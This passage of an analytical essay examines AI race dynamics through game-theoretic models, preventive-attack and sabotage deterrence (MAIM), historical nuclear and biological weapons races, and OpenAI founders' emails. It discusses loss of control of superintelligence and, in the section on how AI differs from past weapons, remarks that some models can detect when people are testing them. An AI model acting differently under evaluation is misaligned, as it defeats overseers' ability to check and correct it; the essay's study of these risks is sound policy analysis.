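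A cautious leader may also tempt its rival to gamble. In their model, with *W* at 1, σ at 0.1 and a capability gap of 0.2, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both countries pause. If only the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance to 38 per cent by racing. When *C* is 2, the leader should pause anyway and the laggard should race. The total risk of catastrophe is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both raced. The leader's caution makes everyone safer but makes the leader much more likely to lose. A leader that is racing because it cannot bear to lose may therefore refuse to pause.

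A leader also has to know how far ahead it is. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring showed a rival was years from AGI, the leader could ignore the competition and deploy only when the benefits justified the risk. But a laggard would learn from the same monitoring when its rival was about to finish, and might then rush out an unsafe system.

### Races without a single finish line

Most of these models end when someone wins, but real AI development may have no such endpoint. Companies release new models every few months, people disagree about what counts as AGI, and the loser of one round usually continues to the next. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country that lost the race might still build its own superintelligence, which could also cause a catastrophe.

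Emery-Xu and colleagues examine part of this problem by letting the loser's precautions affect the overall risk. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1, and both states' precautions matter equally, each state chooses half the safety level it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. If μ is also 1 and the highest score is certain to win, the risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Each state's precautions still set it back in the race, but half of their benefit now depends on the other state.

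On the other hand, if a race has many small prizes, no developer has a reason to bet everything on one of them. If the second developer can copy the first cheaply, *A* − *B* shrinks, and so does the temptation to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues accept that coming second could even be an advantage. Developers would also have time to see who kept their promises and to learn from accidents.

Small risks add up, however. Ten releases that each carry an independent 5 per cent risk of catastrophe have a combined risk of about 40 per cent. It is also uncertain whether accidents would slow the race. Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not deter the racers, because they would still expect the winner to take everything. That prediction would be much weaker if the race had no final winner.

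### When safety work also speeds up progress

The models assume that safety work only puts a developer at a disadvantage, but some of it makes AI more useful. Training an AI system to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to control and easier to sell. Customers may also refuse to give an unreliable system access to their bank accounts or factories.

In the 2013 model, halving the amount by which full precautions lower a team's score has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with maximum enmity, the risk falls from 50 per cent to zero if they know nothing, from 67 to 33 per cent if they know only their own capabilities, and from 67 to 42 per cent if they know both teams' capabilities. Safety techniques that lower a team's score less could therefore greatly reduce the risk, even if the rivals remained enemies.

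Developers would do commercially useful safety work even in a race. A race mostly threatens precautions that bring no commercial benefit, such as leaving a finished model unused while outsiders test it. A model that follows instructions well in ordinary use can still behave dangerously in a situation that nobody tested. Progress on profitable safety work could therefore make developers look more careful without reducing the danger they most need to address.

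Safer technology can also lead to riskier choices. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, making a powerful system less dangerous can lead states to deploy it instead of a weaker but safer one. For example, if the powerful system's risk falls from 30 to 15 per cent and a state therefore chooses it over an alternative with a 5 per cent risk, the risk triples. If the state would have deployed the powerful system anyway, as bitter rivals often would, any reduction in that system's risk makes everyone safer.

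## Why rivals might sabotage or attack the leader

In most models of the race, a country that falls behind can only take more risks or accept defeat. A real government could also try to stop the leader, as both countries do in the single-round version of Root's model.

A *preventive attack* is force or sabotage that a state uses now because it expects a rival to be too strong later. It could range from a cyber operation that ruins a few weeks of training to a missile strike on a data centre. A government that wants nothing its rival has might still attack out of fear.

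### Why promises fail when power shifts

War wastes lives and money, so two governments that agree about who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. One reason they sometimes fight anyway, according to James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is the *commitment problem*: peace may depend on a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops this idea and traces the danger to large, rapid shifts in power. During such a shift, the declining side may lose more by waiting than the rising side can offer it today.

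Suppose two equally strong countries share something worth 100 a year for the next ten years. If they fought, the winner would take all of it, but each side would lose 100 in the war. Fighting is therefore worth 400 to each country on average (a half chance of 1,000, minus 100), while an equal split is worth 500, so both do better by splitting it.

Now suppose one of them is a year away from AGI, after which it would win a war 95 per cent of the time. If the rival waited until then to fight, it would expect to lose 55 (5 per cent of the remaining 900, minus the cost of 100), so it would have to accept whatever the leader offered, even nothing. The rival therefore attacks now, because it can expect 400 from fighting and the leader can hand over at most this year's 100 before AGI arrives.

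Both countries would do better with a binding deal than by fighting. If the leader could commit to giving the rival 45 a year for ten years, the rival would get 450 and the leader 550. But nothing would force the leader to keep its promise once it had AGI, and the rival knows this.

The result changes if power shifts less or war costs more:

| What the rival expects | Most it can get by waiting | What it gets by attacking now |
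|---|---|---|
| The leader's chance of victory rises from 50 to 95% | 100 | 400 |
| The leader's chance of victory rises only to 55% | 405 | 400 |
| The leader's chance rises to 95%, but war costs each side 450 | 100 | 50 |

An attack that only delayed AGI would be worth much less to the rival than one that stopped it. If the two countries kept splitting the prize equally until AGI arrived, each year of delay would be worth 50 to the rival. If the rival lost 100 by attacking, the attack would have to delay AGI by more than two years to be worthwhile.

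Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the commitment problem to AGI. They write that preventive war is particularly plausible if a country will not or cannot credibly commit to not using AGI to dominate others. Some American statements make such a commitment harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei has called for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A president's promise of restraint, even if sincere, would also not bind later presidents.

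Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could let countries make binding commitments that they can't make now, which might eventually help with this problem. But the rival needs a reliable promise before the leader has AGI.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a quick and transparent race might be more stable, because the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states misjudge one another. A short race would leave less time for misjudgements, but Powell's reasoning suggests it would also make it harder for the leader to compensate its rival, because power would shift faster.

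### Acting on a guess

So far we have assumed that the rival knows exactly how close the leader is. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped that assumption in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their theory, a state chooses whether to start a weapons programme. If its enemy could see the programme and would certainly attack it, the state would have no reason to start one, so the threat alone would keep the peace. War becomes possible when the enemy can't see clearly and has to guess. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

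In the bargaining example, a rival that waits gets 500 if the leader is nowhere near AGI. If the leader is a year away, the rival gets 50, its half of this year's prize. Attacking is worth 400 in either case, so the rival should attack once it sees more than a 22 per cent chance that AGI is a year away, even if it thinks the leader is probably nowhere near AGI.

AI makes such guesses harder. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether the computers inside are training a medical model or a military one. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

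Mistrust can build even if neither country wants to dominate the other. In a *security dilemma*, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe, and they respond in kind. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking was easier than defending, and when nobody could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Whether AI would favour attackers is disputed, but it clearly makes defensive and offensive preparations harder to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to fix can find the same flaws in an enemy's.

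### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman use these fears to argue against racing. They accept the assumptions of a race's supporters for the sake of argument, then ask what else would follow from them.

The argument starts from the assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and a way around nuclear deterrence. A second assumption is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Otherwise, there would be no reason to expect China to race, and so less reason for the United States to do so.

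The first conclusion is that a race risks war. If a US project really would end China's ability to deter an attack, China should see it as a threat to its survival. Starting a nuclear war to stop it would be suicidal, but Chinese leaders might hope to contain a limited cyber or conventional attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of this:

- China has not noticed how important superintelligence is. In that case, the United States has no rival to beat.
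- The United States hides its progress. This would be very difficult, because a project of that size would leave traces in energy use, construction and supply chains.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But that requires a close race, in which the United States has no time to spare for safety.

If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the United States gains little from racing. Security good enough to stop the theft would give China more reason to attack. Concentrating the work in a few heavily guarded places would also make one strike more damaging.

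Second, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing imply that loss of control would be both worse and more probable, though they don't estimate how likely it is. An AI that could defeat the armies of superpowers could also defeat the army of the country that built it. And if a decisive advantage requires extremely fast progress, researchers would have very little time to adapt their methods of control to each new system.

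Finally, they argue that winning the race could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. Whoever controlled an AI strong enough to overpower China would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, including Congress and the courts.

The argument works best against people who are certain that superintelligence would be decisive. A government that is less sure could join the race without going to war. In the bargaining example, a rival that saw a 15 per cent chance of imminent AGI would not attack, but it might well speed up its own programme. The close race that Katzke and Futerman describe also resembles the present one, in which China is only months behind. If they are right about it, the lack of time for safety is a more immediate danger than an attack.

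They accept that fear can push a rational government into racing. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. They propose that each side reassure the other. In their illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same, so even weak inspections might provide enough reassurance.

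This result comes mostly from giving racing alone a value of only 2. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the view of people who favour racing, they give racing alone a value of 4 and mutual restraint a value of 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a country would be better off as the only owner of AGI or in a world where nobody had it.

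### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could prevent a dangerous race. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Mazarr explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the idea starts from two reasons a state has to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore disable any project that came close to a monopoly. Every government would expect this, so none would attempt a monopoly.

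The possible measures range from covert interference with training to physical damage to data centres. The strategy also includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and investing enough in AI to remain competitive. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites its suggestion that the United States could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure its rivals. He doubts this would be easy, because the infrastructure is huge, has many backups and belongs mostly to private companies.

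In Debs and Monteiro's terms, MAIM is meant to create the peaceful case, in which everyone can see a forbidden programme and knows that an attack will follow. Its critics doubt that either condition would hold.

In a 2025 commentary, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected, among other things, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

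Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is within a year of AGI, and that analysts raise the alarm in 90 per cent of cases where this is true and 10 per cent of cases where it is false. An alarm would then be right only 32 per cent of the time. The country in the bargaining example attacks when it puts the chance above 22 per cent, so it would go to war over a warning that was probably false.

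Spies might give rivals better information. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, IAPS expects China to follow American development closely and doubts that US companies are secure enough to prevent it. But IAPS adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore have excellent information about American work and still not attack, because it doubted that the work would lead to superintelligence.

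Red lines are also hard to draw for AI. An invasion begins when troops cross a border, but AI improves through many small steps, and Mazarr and his colleagues saw no obvious point at which to strike. A vague threat may deter no one, and although a precise threat is more credible, Mueller notes that it also lets an opponent move safely right up to the line. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote another chapter of the same collection, would tie threats to agreed safety standards, so that states knew in advance what would provoke a response, but rivals would first have to negotiate those standards.

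An attack might also fail. The RAND critics argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney share these doubts in their reply to the proposal, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

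An unconvincing threat of sabotage may speed up the race. A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to block any later attack, so the fear of sabotage would give countries a reason to finish early and in secret. Mazarr thinks MAIM also rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction was relatively stable because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM would instead make striking first a standing policy, and the RAND critics feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

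These objections apply most strongly to open attacks meant to stop a rival completely, and less to small acts of sabotage. As Mueller explains, some attacks on AI would require so few resources that a state might try them even with a poor chance of success. The state might also hope to deny responsibility, which weakens the threat of retaliation. A country that is behind in the race might even welcome retaliation in kind, since it has less to lose if both sides' AI programmes suffer.

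However, attacks that are easier to hide are likely to do less damage. The most plausible result may therefore be a series of covert operations that slow the leader without stopping it. Each would risk escalation if the leader found out who was responsible.

### How likely an attack is

RAND's Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025). He quotes four influences on the decision to attack: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

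For now, most of the factors that affect whether a rival would attack favour peace. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues point out that a rival's AI research looks harmless. A follower that plans to copy the leader's results also has a reason to leave the leader's laboratories intact. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition and don't expect to face a serious strategic disadvantage soon.

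An attack becomes more likely if governments expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. Slow adoption lowers the risk, because a country that is behind can still hope to catch up. Fear of the leader's intentions raises it. In the bargaining example, the country that is behind should wait if it is at least 78 per cent confident that the leader will go on sharing equally after AGI arrives, but most governments would have less confidence than that in an enemy.

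Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which would make the leader the attacker. This makes sense because a government that already has AGI can see what it is worth and may have new weapons that make an attack easier. Suppose the leader in the bargaining example has AGI and takes the full 100 a year, but expects its rival to catch up when eight years remain. It would lose 400 by going back to an equal split, so it would gain from any attack that was certain to stop the rival and in which it lost less than 400.

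A low probability of attack offers little reassurance if leaders misjudge the situation. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Mueller cites Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, with disastrous results. He expects deterrence to work against major wars, whose harms are obvious, but considers limited attacks harder to prevent.

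AI could also make an existing dispute more dangerous. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Even a war that began for other reasons could lead either side to attack the other's AI industry.

### Riding out the transition

Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), tries to make preventive attacks unattractive without threatening any. It builds on the Cold War idea that a country doesn't have to fire at the first warning if it can "ride out" a nuclear attack, meaning survive it and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons as these change. The strategy is meant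 to avoid disaster whatever path AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Spreading work across several protected data centres could improve resilience, because no single strike would be decisive. Rivals would then gain less from an attack. Mueller notes that, unlike building more missiles, this hardly threatens anyone else. It therefore avoids much of the security dilemma. Good defences against AI-enabled weapons would also reduce the leader's advantage and give countries that are behind less reason to panic.

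Mazarr proposes a similar approach called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country can dominate the rest. If an intelligence explosion proved him wrong, resilience would still make sabotage harder, but it would not make the leader's promises more believable. Resilience would also protect the leader's project from the only people trying to stop it, which is a serious drawback if that project is heading towards a loss of control.

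Belief in a huge prize also makes resilience harder to achieve. Spare data centres and strict security cost money and slow research, and Mueller observes that these delays look more serious the more valuable people expect the first AGI to be. He advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do if its rival is already nervous. But he concedes that the US government has less of a voice on this subject than companies, which have strong reasons to promote AGI's potential to investors.

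## What the nuclear and biological weapons races show

Generals and scientists overstated what their rivals' weapons could do long before companies had AGI to promote. Four twentieth-century weapons programmes left good enough records to check parts of the argument: whether a lead became dominance (step 2), whether belief alone could drive a race (step 3), and whether the racers took risks they would otherwise have refused (step 5). People remember these cases because they were dramatic, so the cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

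### The race against a German bomb

The physicists who urged the United States and Britain to build an atomic bomb mostly feared that Germany would build one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and many of the physicists were refugees from Hitler. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German bombs might fall in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed the Germans knew as much as the Americans did.

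That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), German experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country's factories needed the materials and workers for other weapons. No other country was racing to build a bomb, but the United States went on to spend 0.4 per cent of its GDP on the Manhattan Project in 1944.

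This is one of history's clearest examples of step 3. The article that calls the scientists' fear mistaken also says they were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Even a small chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bombs was a strong reason to hurry.

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. The heat might cause nitrogen nuclei to fuse and release more heat, and the reaction might then spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss it with Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that they concluded that only further experiments could confirm the air was safe. The two men continued in the meantime because they were afraid of Germany, according to Nautilus'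 *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

The calculation compares how fast fusion heats the air with how fast hot air loses energy by giving off X-rays. The reaction can spread only if the heating is faster. Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, quickly estimated that nitrogen nuclei repel each other too strongly for this to happen. Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a secret report, which Wiescher and Langanke date to 1946, the year after the first test. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three estimated it from the size of the nuclei and chose pessimistic values wherever they were unsure. Even with these values, they found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and they called for more work because the argument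 was complex and had little experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it even less likely than the report had assumed.

When the Americans exploded the first bomb in July 1945, only a theoretical argument ruled out the possibility that it would ignite the air or sea and end the world. In a 1991 interview with the science writer John Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said it never came to mind during the test. Soon after the war, though, he had been more cautious, telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported.

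Compton may have worried for longer. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Nautilus, Compton would have gone ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million, but Horgan writes that Compton calculated the odds as slightly less than one in three million. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

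If the interview is roughly accurate, Compton's attitude was the opposite of "Better dead than Red". Suppose extinction is worth 0, an Allied victory is worth 100, and building the bomb would guarantee that victory. Someone who refuses to take a risk above three in a million to prevent a safe German victory must value that victory at 99.9997. The figure is so high because Compton thought extinction was incomparably worse than either side winning, not because he thought Nazi rule was nearly as good as freedom. But if an American bomb could ignite the air, a German one could too, so stopping would have protected the world only if Germany had also failed or stopped. A careful AI developer faces the same difficulty today.

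This is only weak evidence for step 5. The race led the physicists to continue before they had an answer, but they took the danger seriously, checked it, and were right that the risk was negligible.

### Why the work continued without a rival

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not rely on this while any definite possibility of a German bomb remained. In November 1944 an American team that had followed the Allied armies into Europe found that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one.

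The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos the next month because his reason for being there had gone. No other scientist did the same. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was to find out whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were happy to let someone else decide how to use their work. Few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue, according to the CERN Courier, although they knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

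Some of the project's leaders also had a new opponent in mind. Rotblat remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory, written down four decades later, and the war with Japan gave the government a reason to continue whatever Groves thought. Still, the episode suggests that reassuring a country about its rival may not be enough to stop a race once thousands of people are working on it.

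### Four years as the only nuclear power

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. If a technical lead naturally became world domination, this should have been a good opportunity. But the bombs came slowly, as figures from the US Department of Energy show:

| Year | Weapons in the stockpile | Weapons built that year |
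|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 |

Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher totals, from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949. In September 1945, American air force planners had asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. On either count, the stockpile did not reach 123 until 1949, the year the American monopoly ended. In early 1947, the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled.

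Some people wanted to use the US monopoly on atomic weapons while it lasted. Groves wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any other country's capacity to make them unless that country was a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman rejected preventive war and in 1950 publicly called it a weapon of dictators.

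The Soviet government didn't behave as though it had lost. It tightened its hold on eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, although it had no atomic bombs and the United States had dozens. A few dozen bombs could have killed enormous numbers of people, but the Soviet army could still have invaded western Europe in response.

This counts against the simplest version of step 2, in which the first country to build a revolutionary weapon automatically dominates the rest. It is harder to tell whether the United States was unable to dominate the world or unwilling to. Its voters wanted their soldiers home, and its leaders had to answer to them. A dictator with the same bombs might have behaved differently, and a stockpile of 170 in 1946 would have tested anyone's restraint much more.

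The monopoly also ended sooner than many American officials had expected, partly because Soviet spies had stolen the design. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American rush to build a bomb helped the Soviet Union get one sooner, because without that rush there would have been no secrets to steal.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. A government report early that year, which drew heavily on Oppenheimer's ideas, proposed an international authority to control the dangerous parts of atomic energy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the proposal relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Williams (2005) recounts that Baruch told the United Nations that June that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead".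 The version he presented added penalties for violators that no country could veto.

The main obstacle to the Baruch Plan was the order of its steps. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb programme first, while the United States kept its bombs until the new system was working. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls what the Soviets would have got in return a "pinky promise". The Soviets wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, which would have left Washington relying on Soviet promises. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, was much weaker than the system the plan had proposed.

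The Baruch Plan ran into the commitment problem again, because neither side could convince the other that it would behave well later. Better terms might not have been enough, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and the Americans were testing bombs in the Pacific within weeks of Baruch's speech. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if both sides wanted an agreement.

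Still, it is remarkable that a country with a monopoly made such an offer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. According to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, an extremely disruptive technology can make such schemes politically possible, especially when people already feel that world politics is in crisis. For AGI, the timing of an offer may matter as much as its terms. A leader has the most to offer before its rival catches up, but that is also when it feels the least need to compromise.

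### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), then launched the first satellite. American intelligence agencies soon predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. Analysts at RAND feared that these missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

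The boast was false. A secret intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on the problem, later disclosed the figures, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes. The US Army and Navy had doubted the higher estimates all along, but officials had ignored their doubts.

By then the United States had hurried its own ICBMs into service. These missiles arrive so quickly that a president may have only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack is real. Both countries would probably have built them eventually, but the mistake brought that danger some years sooner. It may also have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1961 the US government announced that it was well ahead, which exposed the Soviet Union's weakness. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles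 in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his lack of ICBMs.

A tenfold lead in ICBMs didn't let the United States dominate the Soviet Union either. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy had far more nuclear weapons in total than Khrushchev but still had to worry that a few Soviet weapons would get through. This supports Fearon's view that a rival needs only a small surviving force to deter an attack.

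The case is strong evidence for step 3, but it doesn't mean that governments should always doubt reports of a rival's progress. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first and could have built many more than four. Americans had also made the opposite mistake with the Soviet atomic bomb, which came earlier than they expected. In both cases, the United States needed better information. It got this for missiles when satellites began to photograph Soviet launch sites. Governments may find it harder to correct a mistake about AI. The AI expert Missy Cummings, also quoted in the Bulletin, warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so lead others to chase abilities that nobody has.

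People who benefit from a race are also poor judges of whether one exists. The US Air Force made some of the highest estimates of the number of Soviet missiles, and it would operate most of the American ones. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying about China to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

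President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer.

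Many of those involved believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he stopped believing this only when he visited abandoned American facilities in 1991. The United States may have encouraged the mistake. The historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that American double agents fed Moscow false reports of secret weapons work, which could have persuaded Soviet leaders that Nixon's announcement was a trick.

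The Soviet biological weapons programme was dangerous even though nobody used its weapons in a war. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Other laboratories worked with smallpox and plague, which, unlike anthrax, spread easily from person to person.

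The Soviet programme had other causes besides fear of the Americans. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and leading biologists saw military funding as a way to rebuild a field that Stalin's hostility to genetics had ruined. Officials who wanted the programme for such reasons would also have found it convenient to believe that the enemy was cheating. Neither side expected biological weapons to bring world domination, so this was not a race for a decisive prize. It is better evidence that a treaty without inspections may fail to reassure the countries that sign it.

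The Soviet biological weapons programme also shows that a large project can be kept secret. Western governments had suspicions but learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence project would be too large to hide. Its data centres would be much easier to see than a laboratory, but a government might still hide what they were for, as the Soviet Union did with its buildings.

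### How AI differs from these weapons

Governments ran all four programmes, while private companies lead AI development. Truman could have cancelled the Manhattan Project with one order, and no American competitor would have continued the work. If Anthropic stopped today, OpenAI and Google would still be developing AI. AI also earns money long before it has any military use, so a company that stopped would lose customers as well as its place in the race. But a government can regulate a company on its own territory much more easily than it can restrain a foreign army.

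AI companies also reveal more than the bomb programs did. Lawfare notes that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Soviet spies needed years to learn the secrets of the bomb, while AI developers can simply read many of their rivals' ideas. A four-year monopoly on AGI therefore looks unlikely as long as developers keep publishing and selling their work.

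A second difference favours the leader in AI. An AI system could help build its successor and could copy itself onto every available chip, whereas having 13 atomic bombs did not help the United States design or build the fourteenth. The American monopoly brought little power partly because the stockpile grew slowly. The monopoly is therefore good evidence about a gradual lead in AI but much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion.

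The third difference is that AI could cause a disaster without anyone using it as a weapon. Rendall and colleagues regard falling behind and going to war as familiar dangers of an arms race, and loss of control as a new one. The two closest precedents are the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. But the physicists of 1942 had one question about nitrogen, which they could answer with a calculation that used pessimistic assumptions and that others could check. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether an AI system will stay under control. Researchers must also answer the question again for each new model, and some models can now detect when people are testing them.

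Negotiators in 1946 had also seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. BlueDot Impact's collection warns that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control them. After Hiroshima, the threat of retaliation gave governments a strong reason not to use their bombs, but that threat would not prevent an accident with an AI system that its developers believed was safe.

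## What AI companies and governments have said and done

AI developers have written a great deal about why they want to be first. Their statements are good evidence that people at the centre of the industry believe in a huge prize (step 3). But a company can believe in the prize and still test its models carefully, so we need evidence of conduct to show that the belief leads to recklessness (step 5), such as a company weakening its safeguards or cutting tests short because a rival was close behind.

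### The founders' emails

OpenAI began partly as an attempt to beat Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google already owned the AI company DeepMind. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

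By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars and were negotiating over a new for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control and the post of chief executive. In September his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might become a dictator, and they said it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become one himself. Musk ended the talks the same day.

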